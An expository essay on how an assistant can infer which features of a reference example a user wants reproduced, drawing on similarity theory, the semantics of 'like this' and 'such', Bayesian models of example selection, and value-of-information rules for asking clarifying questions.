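# Inferring Which Features of a Reference Example a User Wants Reproduced

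## What a request to copy an example leaves open

People often explain what they want by showing an assistant, human or machine, an example and asking for another like it. The example has many properties, but the user cares about only some of them and seldom says which. The assistant has to infer the user's intent from the request and the example.

The owner of a small clinic, for instance, needs a web page. She sends an AI assistant the page of a bakery and writes, "make mine like this". The sentence is easy to understand and the bakery's page is in plain view. What the assistant lacks is her reason for liking it. Suppose she would sort a dozen of the page's features as follows if somebody went through them with her:

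| Feature | On the bakery's page | For the clinic's page |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | One column under a large photograph | Intended |
| Palette | Cream and dark green | Intended |
| Tone | Short, friendly sentences addressed to "you" | Intended |
| Length | Two screens from top to bottom | Intended |
| Booking button | Always in view (the bakery takes bookings for cake tastings) | Intended |
| Typeface | A rounded serif | Harmless if copied |
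| Menu | Four links | Harmless if copied |
| Opening hours | Beside the map | Harmless if copied |
| Picture corners | Slightly rounded | Harmless if copied |
| Name | The bakery's | Unwanted |
| Subject of the photographs | Loaves and cakes | Unwanted |
| Spelling | "recieve" in the second paragraph | Unwanted |

The *reference* is the example she points to, and a *feature* is any property of it that the new page could share or lack. Her *intended features* are layout, palette, tone, length and the booking button. Everything else in the table is *incidental*, meaning that the bakery's page has it but she did not ask for it.

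Another owner could send the same page with the same four words and want something else. A dentist with a blue sign may care only about the layout and the booking button, and a green page would annoy him. Even the spelling mistake could be the main thing an owner wants copied, for example if the bakery were called Kwik Bake and the owner wanted a similarly jokey name.

### The problem in symbols

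Let *r* be the reference, and number its features from 1 to *n*. Write φᵢ(*r*) for the value that feature *i* has on the reference, so that the palette's value is "cream and dark green". The user has in mind a set *F*, some subset of the *n* features, and an output *y* meets the request when

φᵢ(*y*) = φᵢ(*r*) for every *i* in *F*.

The reference constrains *y* only on the features in *F*. The assistant sees *r* and a few words from the user, but not *F*. With twelve features, there are 2¹² = 4,096 candidate sets. The words "like this" rule out few of them, because the user is asking for a resemblance without specifying in what respect, which has to be inferred from context.

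Features outside *F* must still meet the owner's other requirements. The clinic's page should use the clinic's own name, and ordinary spelling rules exclude "recieve". Copying an incidental feature is harmful only if its value on *r* conflicts with something else the owner cares about.

*F* sorts features only into "in" and "out", but requests can make finer distinctions. *RefCraft* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sets test tasks in which an AI agent builds a web page from screenshots of other pages. It divides a page into layout, palette, typography, components, interaction and overall visual character, and gives each one of five labels: *copy*, *adapt* (keep only some characteristics), *invert* (deliberately avoid what the reference does), *specify* (follow the written instruction instead) or *ignore*. *F* can represent *adapt* if the features are fine enough, for example by including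 "warm colours" and leaving out "this exact green". But then nobody can give the assistant a finished list of features, and it also has to guess how finely to divide the page. *F* cannot represent *invert*, as when an owner writes "like this, but less cosy" and is using the reference partly as an example of what to avoid.

The owner may also be unsure of *F* herself. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* that users lack perfect introspection and struggle to put their preferences into words. The clinic owner may not realize she cares about the green until she sees a draft in blue.

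Companies that sell design assistants handle this problem in different ways. In *Get started with Claude Design*, a help page for its design tool, Anthropic tells users to upload screenshots of competitors' products or other visual inspiration, which it calls useful for "make it look like this" requests. Create, which makes a tool for building apps, lists "Make it look like this" on its own among its weaker prompts. It asks users to specify what to take from the reference, such as layout and spacing, and what to ignore, such as colours and wording, which in effect means writing out *F*. The website builder Lindo instead fixes one *F* for everybody. It considers the layout, colours, typography and visual density of a reference site, and uses the customer's own business name and description. That would suit the clinic owner fairly well, though Lindo's list doesn't include tone. It would suit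 the dentist with the blue sign badly unless he mentioned it.

### Over-copying and under-copying

An assistant that does not know *F* can make two kinds of error. *Over-copying* is reproducing incidental features that the user does not want, such as loaves on the clinic's page. *Under-copying* is failing to reproduce intended features, as when the page is tidy and correctly spelled but the booking button is buried in a menu. Under-copying rarely produces a neutral page, because the assistant has to put something in place of the missing features. In Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it*, the designer warns that Claude, the company's AI model, falls back on one of a few favourite styles when nobody directs it, and that regular users would probably recognise them.

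Avoiding one error tends to cause the other. A near-clone of the bakery's page has all five features the owner wanted, but also the three unwanted ones. If the assistant builds a page without looking at the bakery's, it avoids the unwanted features but misses all five wanted ones, unless it includes some by chance.

Between these extremes, an assistant could rank the twelve features by how likely the owner is to want them, then copy from the top of the ranking down to a cut-off. Moving the cut-off down one place adds one feature to the copy. If the owner intended that feature, there is one fewer omission. If she did not want it, there is one more intrusion. If it is harmless, nothing changes for her. So as the assistant copies more, the number of missed features never rises and the number of unwanted ones never falls.

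An assistant that ranked the features perfectly could stop at the right place, but it would already know *F* for practical purposes. Real rankings contain mistakes. Suppose the user wants the tone of the sentences but not the photographs of bread, and the assistant ranks the photographs higher because they fill half the screen and the tone is easy to overlook. Every cut-off then produces at least one error. If the assistant stops before the photographs, it leaves out the tone, and if it continues to the tone, it also copies the photographs. Copying more or fewer features exchanges one error for the other. Only better evidence about *F* reduces both, and when no more is available, the choice of which error to risk depends on how bad each would be for the user.

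### Failures that look similar

The clinic owner can end up with a page she dislikes for reasons that have nothing to do with *F*.

In one kind of ambiguity, the task is clear but the input is not. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". Someone asked whom "her" refers to understands the task, but the sentence doesn't settle the answer. The clinic's equivalent would be a screenshot too blurry to show the typeface. A sharper screenshot of the bakery's page would show the typeface, but not whether the clinic's owner wants the same green.

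Tamkin and colleagues contrast this with ambiguity in the task itself. If the sentence "The duck is in the canyon" is labeled X, X might mean that the sentence mentions an animal or an outdoor place. An example is *underspecified* when it fits two or more rules equally well. A second labeled sentence, about a duck in a kitchen, would show which of the two rules applies. The bakery's page is also underspecified, and the owner sent no other example.

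*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates requests that have several valid readings, each leading to a potentially complete result, from requests that lack something needed to finish the job. "Make mine like this" has several valid readings. The clinic's telephone number is a missing fact, and the assistant can't get it by studying the bakery's page. The assistant can notice the blank where the number should go, but a wrong guess about *F* is harder to notice because it produces a complete page that isn't the one she wanted.

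An agent can also fail because it lacks the skill to do what was asked. Wang and colleagues choose their labels first, then have a language model turn them into a natural-sounding instruction, such as to borrow the palette of one page and the layout of another. An agent that delivers the wrong layout has failed to carry out a clear request. The clinic owner's assistant has the opposite job, because it receives the page and four words and must infer the labels. Skill at copying does not help with that. When Anthropic introduced its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model could rebuild a web app's source code from screenshots alone. An assistant with that ability could reproduce nearly all of the bakery's page and still not know which parts to keep.

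### Ideas from neighbouring fields

Roboticists faced a version of this problem long before people asked chatbots to make web pages. A *demonstration* is a recorded performance of a task for a person or machine to learn from. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines *imitation learning* as a process in which a machine observes an expert's behaviour and acquires a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. The data are usually pairs of a situation the expert faced and the action the expert took.

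The two surveyors note that how closely the learner should match the expert is ambiguous. Some tasks need the exact path, while others allow a different path to a similar end. This is the question of *F* again, applied to movements instead of palettes. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a small case of under-copying in which a robot sets an object down in the correct place but violates a requirement to grasp it by the handle.

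A *reward function* assigns a number to each combination of situation and action. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator acts to collect a high total, and works backwards from demonstrations to the reward function. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a shift from "how" the expert solves a task to "why" the expert behaves that way. Knowing why would help a good deal at the clinic, because if the owner likes the bakery's page for letting visitors book quickly, a different button that does the same job will please her. But demonstrations seldom identify a single reward function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the inverse problem ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same behaviour the best one.

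Language models, the systems behind most current AI assistants, can use examples without further training. A user puts a few examples in the prompt, the material the model receives with a request, and the model adapts its answer to them. Its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, don't change. Examples given this way are called *in-context* or *few-shot examples*, and the bakery's page becomes one when the owner attaches it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to vary their examples enough that the model "doesn't pick up unintended patterns". This helps prevent over-copying, but it requires several examples. A single example has no such variation, so any of its features could be the pattern.

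*Preference elicitation* means drawing out what a person wants, through questions, choices or examples to judge, instead of relying on the person to state it in full. Li and colleagues describe a user who says they enjoy reading tennis articles. The user may follow the competitive circuit or want a better serve, and a few sample articles might not settle whether tennis-themed satire counts. The paper's aim is to minimise a weighted sum,

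α × (the user's time and mental effort) + β × (the gap between the model's choices and the user's own),

where α and β express how much each matters. Going through all twelve features with the clinic owner would shrink the gap and use up her afternoon. "Make mine like this" costs her almost nothing and leaves the gap wide. Tiwari (2026), in *GUIDE*, which describes a system that learns preferences through conversation, calls measuring what users prefer a fundamental challenge of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend.

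### When the work takes hours

A wrong guess about *F* is easy to correct while the owner is watching. The assistant returns a draft within a minute, she writes "not the green", and the next draft is blue. But assistants now work on a single request for far longer. Anthropic's product page for its model *Claude Fable 5.2* describes work on ambiguous problems that runs for days.

Suppose the clinic owner asks for a whole site like the bakery's, with forty pages, a booking system, reminder e-mails and forms for new patients. Early on, the assistant decides that the bakery's friendly tone is incidental and uses the usual clinical tone instead. Every page, reminder and form is then written that way. Or suppose the assistant copies the bakery's booking form, including a rule that customers can't book for the same day, which makes sense for cakes. Patients can then no longer book same-day appointments,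 and the owner may first hear of this from a patient.

The number of guesses also grows. In the original request, the owner cares about eight features, five that she wants and three that she doesn't. If an assistant guesses each one correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all eight right about 43% of the time (0.9⁸). With forty such features, it gets them all right about 1.5% of the time.

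Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to the company's agent for office work, describes a comparable problem in budgeting. If the model misreads a run rate (such as the current pace of spending) early on, the error carries into every later projection. The company offers two protections: the model checks its results as it works, and the user can watch the plan and correct a wrong step in one sentence before it affects the finished output. Both work better for figures than for *F*. The model can check a run rate against the spreadsheet, but no file records the owner's *F*. A user skimming the plan would also see nothing wrong with a step like "write the text in a professional tone," even if it misreads *F*.

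The assistant could stop and ask, but in long tasks this also has drawbacks. Pu and colleagues identify three: the question interrupts the user, work may stall until the answer comes, and too many questions reduce the user's confidence. If the user has gone home for the evening, they won't see a question about tone until morning, so the assistant can either wait or write forty pages based on a guess.

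## What "like this" means in language and logic

The clinic owner has told her assistant that her page should resemble the bakery's. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (French translation, Goodman, 2020) implies that this tells the assistant almost nothing. One of its examples is similar to "make mine like this". A man is told to do again what he has just done. Goodman suggests he could sensibly ask whether to swat another fly or repeat a dance movement, since both descriptions fit the same swing of his arm.

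Sometimes an outside standard settles whether two things count as the same. Two performances are of the same symphony if both follow the score, however different they sound. Whether two experiments are the same depends on the theory under test. For ordinary actions, Goodman finds only the aims and interests of whoever is grouping them, and the bakery's page has no definite outside standard either.

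### Why counting shared features fails

Goodman tries the obvious ways to define similarity without naming a respect in which things are similar. If two things need to share only one property, everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. A more promising idea is that things are more similar the more properties they share, which Goodman tests with a short calculation.

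If a property is defined as the set of things that have it, and the world contains *n* things, then any two things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, because each of the other *n* − 2 things can be either in or out of a set that contains both. In a world of three things, for example, every pair shares exactly two properties, belonging to that pair and belonging to the trio. By this count, the bakery's page has as much in common with a teapot as with another bakery's page.

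The argument depends on counting every collection as a property, including "being either the bakery's page or the teapot", which no customer has in mind. Goodman's reply to the suggestion of counting only important properties is that importance changes with context and interest. At an airport, a bystander may group suitcases by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers about destination and ownership.

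Naming the respect removes the ambiguity but makes the word "similar" redundant. "The two pages are similar in having a booking button" means that both have a booking button. Goodman therefore compares the phrase "is similar to" with a blank that speakers fill in differently each time. He thinks everyday talk can still work because the circumstances of a conversation can determine which respects are meant. A designer who had spent the morning at the clinic might find "like this" clear, but the assistant has the same words with much less of the context.

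### Tversky's formula

The psychologist Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, gave importance a place in a formula. Let *A* be the set of features of object *a*, and *B* the set of features of object *b*. The similarity of *a* to *b* is then

S(*a*, *b*) = θ·f(*A* ∩ *B*) − α·f(*A* − *B*) − β·f(*B* − *A*).

The first term covers the features the two share, the second those that only *a* has, and the third those that only *b* has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, which depends on factors such as intensity and familiarity. The weights θ, α and β are zero or more and can change with the task.

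Let *a* be a draft of the clinic's page and *b* the bakery's page. With positive weights, each salient bakery feature that the assistant adds to the draft raises the score. An assistant that took "like this" to mean "as similar as possible" would therefore score highest by returning the bakery's page, including the loaves and the misspelling "recieve". To avoid that, f would have to give the incidental features no weight, and finding such an f is the original problem of finding *F*. Tversky did not intend the formula to solve that problem. He describes an object's feature list as the product of an earlier process, in which people extract what is relevant from everything they know about the object.

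Even the list of features may be hard to pin down. Shanon (1988) objects in *On the similarity of features* that people identify features by judging similarities, so nobody can define them in advance or apart from a context. In one of Shanon's examples, several aunts inspect a newborn nephew and each sees a different ancestor's features in his face.

*Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) describes Tversky's best-known evidence on context, a study in which participants chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden's share fell to 14% and Hungary's rose to 60%. Tversky's explanation was that people grouped the countries by political system when Poland was an option, which put Austria with Sweden, and by geography when Norway was an option, which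 put Austria with Hungary.

Another possible explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden, its closest substitute, while Poland's former votes went to Hungary. If all of Poland's 15% had gone to Hungary, Hungary would have reached 51% without anyone changing their mind about what matters. Evers and Lakens (2014) tested the effect again in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*. Once they ruled out this kind of substitution, their meta-analysis found no sign of a remaining effect. The country figures are therefore poor evidence that the options on offer change which features count.

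### Respects that the comparison supplies

Medin and colleagues agree with Goodman that two things are similar only in particular respects, but they argue that comparing the things determines those respects systematically. Their own experiments don't depend on the country study.

In one experiment, 24 students listed the similarities and differences between pairs of drawings. Most sets included an ambiguous drawing, such as a figure that had three or four prongs depending on whether the viewer counted a stub at one end. Students tended to describe this figure as having three prongs when it appeared beside a figure with exactly three, and four when it appeared beside a four-pronged figure. An average of 15.75 descriptions per set agreed with the neighbouring drawing, while 4.86 fitted the other reading. When the drawings were unambiguous, the pattern reversed, and students mostly mentioned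 features that set a drawing apart from its neighbour.

In another experiment, 63 students rated the similarity of words from 1 to 9. Black and white scored 2.2 when shown alone, but 4.0 when red was also on the screen. Medin and colleagues suggest that people mainly notice the contrast between black and white when the two appear alone, and that adding red makes them notice that both are ends of the grey scale. A rating of overall similarity, which researchers also collect for generated images, can therefore reflect different respects from one trial to the next.

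The order of comparison had a smaller effect. Students were more likely to mention farms when asked how similar dogs are to cows than when asked how similar cows are to dogs. Across 17 word pairs, two judges agreed that 368 of the shared features fitted the second-named thing better and that 312 fitted the first better. In "make mine like this", the reference comes second, so if this small effect carries over, features typical of the bakery will come to mind slightly too easily.

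Medin and colleagues also answer the charge that "similar" is superfluous, arguing that a speaker may leave the respects unnamed to allow for common properties that nobody has noticed yet. This seems right about many requests. The clinic owner may think the bakery's page works and want whatever makes it work, including things she couldn't list. If she had asked only for green, one column and a booking button, her request would have left those things out.

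An assistant can't learn from any of this what one particular owner wants. The experiments show tendencies in groups of students comparing things that already existed. The clinic's page doesn't exist yet, so the assistant has to decide in which respects it should resemble the example in order to make it.

### A semantics for "a table like this"

Linguists have built the missing respects into the meaning of the phrase itself. Gust and Umbach (2014), in *Interpreting similarity using attribute spaces and generalized measure functions*, analyse the German word *so*, which does the work of "such" or "like this" in English. Suppose somebody points at a table and says that Berta has a table like this. On their account the sentence is true if there is some *x* such that

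*x* is a table, Berta has *x*, and SIM(*x*, *t*, *F*).

Here *t* is the table the speaker is pointing at, and *F* contains the features of comparison, perhaps height, material, colour and number of legs. This *F* has nearly the same role as the clinic owner's *F*, but it also specifies how finely to measure each feature.

SIM stands for similarity, which Gust and Umbach define as being impossible to tell apart on *F*. A measure function μ turns each object into a list of values. For a car the list might be diesel, 150 horsepower, five doors. *F* also contains classifiers, which are yes-or-no tests on those values, such as whether the car is high-powered. Then

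SIM(*x*, *t*, *F*) holds if and only if *p*(μ(*x*)) = *p*(μ(*t*)) for every classifier *p* in *F*.

If the only tests are whether a car is diesel and whether it has over 140 horsepower, a diesel car with 150 horsepower counts as similar to one with 200, even though a driver could tell them apart. If we add a test for over 180 horsepower, they are no longer similar. Likewise, a terracotta page counts as "like the bakery's" if the test is for warm colours, but not if it is for dark green.

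This suits requests better than Tversky's score does, because similarity on *F* is all or nothing. A clinic page that matches the bakery's on every test in *F* is fully "like this", and sharing other features with the bakery's page, such as loaves, would not make it more similar in this sense.

According to *Genericity in similarity* (Guerrini, 2022), English "like" works in much the same way: to be like somebody is to match that person on the relevant attributes. Speakers can also name the attributes, as in "in terms of personality, she's just like her father". Adjectives are even more specific, since "make it this long" can only refer to length. A noun gives a weaker hint. Medin and colleagues cite an experiment in which children saw an object and heard either "Can you find another one?" or "Can you find another wug?" The made-up noun made them more likely to choose by shape than by size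 or texture.

### What "such a bike" can pick up

So far *F* could contain anything that context makes relevant. Stolterfoht and Umbach (2024), in *The role of features of similarity in ad-hoc kind construction*, accept Goodman's point that similarity is trivial unless the respects are specified, but they find the choice of respects "severely constrained". The evidence is pairs of sentences, mostly from the slides of a talk, *Ad hoc kind formation by similarity* (Umbach, 2016). The first sentence mentions a feature, and the test is whether "such" in the second can carry it over. From "Anna has an electric bike. Berta has such a bike, too", a listener can gather that Berta's bike is electric. If "electric" is replaced with "new", the listener learns nothing about the age of Berta's bike.

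| What Anna has | Does "Berta has such a …, too" carry the feature over? |
|---|---|
| A bike with gears | Yes |
| An electric bike | Yes |
| An old and rusty bike | Yes |
| A Greek bike | Doubtful |
| A new bike | No |
| A new iPhone | Yes, meaning the new version |
| A Japanese car | Yes |
| A heavily dented car | Yes |
| A car with a CD player | Doubtful |
| A car with a parking ticket | Doubtful |

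The judgments concern German sentences, and the Japanese car example comes from Stolterfoht and Umbach. The same adjective can mean different things with different nouns. "New" describes a bike's age or when somebody bought it, while a "new iPhone" is a particular model.

Actions follow a similar pattern. If Anna cooked the chicken in a wok and Berta cooked the duck "like this", Berta used a wok too. But if Anna cooked the chicken in the garden or in secret, "like this" doesn't imply that Berta did the same. It also doesn't imply that Berta cooked at the same speed, unless the speaker mentions speed, as in "this quickly".

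Umbach also describes a series of studies in which people rated the naturalness of sentences like these on a five-point scale from clumsy to smooth. The prediction was that "such" would sound bad with evaluative features and with features that depend, in a broad sense, on the speaker's situation, and good with others. For actions, manner and method were expected to sound good, and places and mental attitudes bad. Umbach reports that the results were "more or less as predicted", which supports the direction of the effect, but gives no participant numbers or average ratings, so its size is unknown.

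The interviews are more revealing. One bad item described a dressing table with the initials of a dead grandmother, Elizabeth, and then said that a friend had "such a dressing table, too". The sentence was fine when the table had three big mirrors instead of the initials. Interviewers asked people whether they could imagine a situation in which the bad sentence would work. People typically answered that Grandma Elizabeth had a business making dressing tables and put her initials on all of them, which makes the initials a brand.

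### Features that make a kind

Umbach's explanation is that "such a bike" creates a kind of bike on the spot, and that only some features can define a kind. A feature must have what the psychologists Prasada and Dillingham call a principled connection to the kind, meaning that a thing has the feature because it is that kind of thing. For example, dogs have four legs because they are dogs, but being a dog doesn't explain why many of them are brown.

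The explanation comes with two tests. First, "a bike with gears is a kind of bike" sounds fine, but "a new bike is a kind of bike" sounds wrong. Second, one can say "Berta's bike has gears because it is a bike like Anna's", but hardly "Berta's bike is new because it is a bike like Anna's".

The rule accounts for the grandmother's initials and the iPhone. It may also explain why Japanese cars pass and Greek bikes don't, if people recognise Japanese cars as a type but not Greek bikes. Dents are harder to explain, because a car gets them by accident and they still pass. Battered cars could count as a familiar kind, but then the rule risks explaining every judgment after the fact. The interviews point to the same weakness, because a short story was enough to turn a bad feature into a good one. Nobody can use the rule to make predictions without first establishing which kinds the people in the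 conversation recognise.

### From bikes to requests

The "kind of" test gives mostly sensible results for the bakery's page. A one-column page is a kind of web page, and so is a page with a booking button or a chatty tone. A page that misspells "receive" as "recieve" in its second paragraph is not, and neither is a page with this particular bakery's name on it. But a page about bread is also a kind of web page, so bread passes the test, and the assistant has to exclude it because the clinic doesn't sell any. The test also can't distinguish what the clinic owner wants from what the dentist with the blue sign wants, since a green page is a kind of web page for both of them but only the clinic owner wants one.

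The rule gives similar results for letters. Suppose a tenant gives an assistant a neighbour's letter to their landlord and asks for one like it. Formal letters, one-page letters and letters of complaint are kinds of letter, but letters dated 3 March and letters with coffee stains are not. By this rule, the assistant should keep the formality and drop the date, which is almost certainly right.

If the person asking makes film props and needs a second copy of the letter for another take, the copy must have the same date and stain. A defender of the rule can answer that "copies of this letter" are also a kind, and that the stain helps define it. As in the grandmother's furniture example, this answer saves the rule, but the assistant would have to know what the prop maker wanted before applying it.

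Evaluative features are a problem for the rule in more ordinary requests. If "such" can't carry over "beautiful" or "convincing", the rule leaves out what may be the most common reason for sending someone an example, which is that the example is good. The tenant, for instance, probably chose the neighbour's letter because it got the boiler repaired.

Users' requests also differ from the sentences Umbach studied. In most of the test items, the first sentence names one feature, and the listener only has to decide whether "such" refers back to it. The clinic owner names no feature, so the assistant has to choose among a dozen. Berta's bike also already had its features before anyone compared it with Anna's, whereas an assistant makes the new page from the old one. The new page really could contain the misspelling "recieve" because it is a page like the bakery's, so the "because" test no longer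 separates the good features from the bad.

The rule is still a reasonable default, and a probability model can include it by giving accidental features a low starting weight. Speakers who want an accidental feature usually have a reason to mention it, just as a cook who cares about speed has to say "this quickly". The prop maker would probably mention that the stain matters, but someone who has been looking at the stain all week might assume that it was obvious.

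## A probability model of what the user meant

An assistant can give accidental features a low starting weight, and it can also use the user's choice of reference as evidence. The clinic owner could have sent thousands of other pages, and they would be more likely to choose the bakery's page if they wanted some sets of features than if they wanted others.

Write P(*F*) for the *prior*, the probability the assistant gives a feature set before it sees the reference. The *likelihood*, P(*r* | *F*), is the probability that a user with *F* in mind would send *r*. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the probability of *F* once the reference has arrived:

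P(*F* | *r*) = P(*r* | *F*) P(*F*) / Σ P(*r* | *F′*) P(*F′*),

where the sum runs over every candidate set *F′*. The probability that the user intends one particular feature is the total posterior of all the sets that contain it.

The prior can include whatever the assistant knows about such requests in general, for example that people rarely want misspellings. The likelihood is harder to specify. A reference matches itself on every feature, so a single reference can't rule out any set *F*, and all 4,096 sets for the bakery's page remain possible. The reference can only change their relative probabilities, by an amount that depends on how the user chose it.

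### A gallery of posters

Suppose a gallery holds 100 posters. Fifty have two columns, ten are teal, and five are teal with two columns. A user picks a teal two-column poster and asks for one like it. The assistant considers whether the user wants two columns in any colour, teal in any layout, or both. Experience with earlier customers suggests priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively.

If the user picked at random among the posters that fit, someone who cared only about the two columns would have picked this one with probability 1/50, and someone who cared only about the teal would have picked it with probability 1/10.

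| What the user wants | Prior | Posters that fit | Prior ÷ posters that fit | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 0.6 | 50 | 0.012 | 0.19 |
| Colour only | 0.3 | 10 | 0.030 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.1 | 5 | 0.020 | 0.32 |

The posteriors are the numbers in the fourth column divided by their sum, 0.062. The probability that the user meant colour is 0.81 (colour only plus both), and the probability that they meant layout is 0.52. Layout alone was twice as probable as colour alone before the pick, but colour alone is now two and a half times as probable as layout alone.

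This is the *size principle*. An example supports a narrow hypothesis more strongly than a broad one if somebody picked it from the cases that fit. The effect compounds, so if the user independently picks a second teal, two-column poster, the posteriors become 0.03, 0.41 and 0.55.

Now suppose the gallery's front page shows each visitor one random poster, and the user sees the teal two-column one and says "like this". She would have said this whichever of the three things she wanted, so the likelihoods are equal and the posteriors are the same as the priors. She intended the layout with probability 0.7 and the colour with probability 0.4.

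Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths call these two situations strong and weak sampling in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (2014). Actual users probably fall between them. If the assistant treats the two as equally likely, the probability is 0.75 for colour and 0.54 for layout. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently.

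This dispute doesn't matter if the user's second reference is a teal poster with one column. Somebody who wanted two columns would not have sent it, so "layout only" and "both" drop to 0 and "colour only" rises to 1 under either kind of sampling. Even if one pick in twenty is a slip, drawn at random from the whole gallery, "colour only" still reaches 0.99 under strong sampling. The calculation assumes that the user wants the same features from both references. The assistant would badly misread a user who wants the colour of one and the layout of the other, as in the tasks Wang and colleagues set.

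The size principle also has a drawback that doesn't show up with only three hypotheses. Adding a feature to *F* can only reduce the number of things that fit, so the principle favours the set containing every feature most of all. Rare features get the largest boost, and accidental features are often rare. Suppose that half of a thousand web pages have a single column and only the bakery's has both a single column and the misspelling "recieve". The principle then multiplies the odds that the user wants both features, rather than the column alone, by 500. Prior odds of 1 to 10,000 become 1 to 20, which is far too high for a typing error.

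The mistake is assuming that the clinic owner picked her reference at random. She didn't survey a thousand pages, and she probably never noticed the spelling. An assistant can detect many features in a reference, so it would copy too many if it applied the size principle to all of them.

### When the user picks an example to inform

A user who wants to be understood may not pick at random either. If she cared only about the columns and thought for a moment about how the assistant would read her choice, she would avoid the teal posters, because the colour would be a distraction. Shafto and colleagues describe this kind of choice with two equations. Let *h* be the concept a teacher wants to convey and *d* the examples:

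P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α

P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) P(*h*)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to the right concept, and α measures how strongly. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows how the teacher chooses. Each equation depends on the other's result, so one way to solve them is to start with random picks, calculate what the learner would infer, recalculate what the teacher would pick, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

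In the gallery, a user who wants only two columns can make this clear by picking one of the 45 two-column posters without teal. A user who wants only teal can pick one of the five teal posters with one column. A user who wants both has no clearer choice than a teal two-column poster, so picking one is evidence for "both". After one round with α = 1, the value that Shafto and colleagues used throughout, the posteriors are 0.06 for layout only, 0.46 for colour only and 0.48 for both. Further rounds bring them to 0, 0.5 and 0.5. With α = 2, which represents a user who tries harder to be clear, the posterior for "both" rises to 1.

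Shafto and colleagues tested the theory with a game in which one person teaches another the position of a rectangle on a board by marking points inside or outside it. Eighteen students played the teacher. Adjusted for area, 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of the points they placed outside lay close to its edges. Points in these positions rule out the most alternatives. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points drew rectangles with those points towards the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. Contrary to the theory, when learners saw one inside and one outside point, only those who had first played the teacher tended to put the inside point in a corner.

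A second experiment is closer to the assistant's situation, because it varied both the real source of the examples and what the experimenters told people about it. Eighty-four participants saw three lines of different lengths and judged which other lines belonged to the same category. The experimenters told some participants that a teacher had selected the lines and others that the lines were a random sample, regardless of where the lines came from. Those who believed a teacher had selected the lines generalised less widely.

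*Pedagogical learning* (2017) studies a harder subject, patterns in text that people teach by giving strings that match and strings that don't. It reports that helpful examples come in clusters, unlike independent random draws, and shows how a learning algorithm can use that structure.

An assistant could apply the same idea to what the user says about where a reference came from. "I went through the whole gallery to find you this one" is a reason to use the teaching equations, and so is a set of three references that differ in everything except colour. The clinic owner more likely sent a page she already knew, so an assistant that mistook her for a careful teacher would read meaning into the loaves. Even young children distinguish between an example someone shows them to teach them something and one they come across themselves.

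### Copy, leave out or ask

What the new poster should look like depends on both the posterior and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose copying an unwanted feature has a loss of 1 and missing an intended one has a loss of 2. If a feature is intended with probability *p*, copying it has an expected loss of 1 − *p* and leaving it out has an expected loss of 2*p*. Copying is better whenever *p* is above 1/3.

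With the strong-sampling posteriors, both features clear that threshold.

| What the draft copies | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Layout and colour | 0.68 |
| Colour only | 1.23 |
| Layout only | 2.10 |
| Neither | 2.65 |

Copying both is best even though the probability that the user wants both is only 0.32. The most probable set is "colour only", but a draft based on it would have nearly twice the expected loss, because there is a 52% chance that it leaves out something important. An assistant that acted only on its most probable guess about *F* would therefore choose the wrong poster.

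A question can reduce the expected loss further. Learning for certain whether the user wants the layout removes the 0.48 that the assistant would otherwise expect to lose by copying it needlessly. A question about colour removes 0.19, and the single question "the layout, the colour or both?" could remove the whole 0.68. These are upper limits, since users sometimes give unclear answers and every question takes up their time.

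Under weak sampling, copying both features is still the draft with the lowest expected loss, 0.9, but asking about either feature now reduces that loss by 0.7, because the answer also affects the decision about the other. If the user says she wants two columns, the chance that she also wants teal is only one in seven, so the assistant should drop the teal.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turn this into a general rule. Their system asks a question only if

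expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer > value of acting now.

Nobody can list every intention a user might have, so a language model proposes a few and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates how a user with each intention would answer a candidate question and estimates how much the answer would improve the next action. The system looks only one question ahead, and its estimates depend on whether the proposed intentions include the right one.

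Many earlier systems chose the question that would most reduce uncertainty about the user's intent, which can waste the user's time. For example, the clinic owner doesn't care whether the assistant copies the bakery's rounded serif. An assistant might put the chance that she wants it at one half, where a yes-or-no question resolves the most uncertainty. But if copying the typeface has no downside, the assistant should copy it whatever she answers, so the question has no value.

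Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also count the corrections that users volunteer. Suppose reading and answering the three-way question takes the poster user 0.2 units of effort. If she will look at the draft anyway, and can correct it with one remark that also takes 0.2 units, the assistant should draft first. She will need the remark with probability 0.68, so the average effort is about 0.14. Once a correction takes more than about 0.3 units, as it would if the mistake ran through forty finished pages, asking first takes less effort on average. In their experiments with simulated users, the system asked less when users could correct it afterwards.

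### What choices alone cannot reveal

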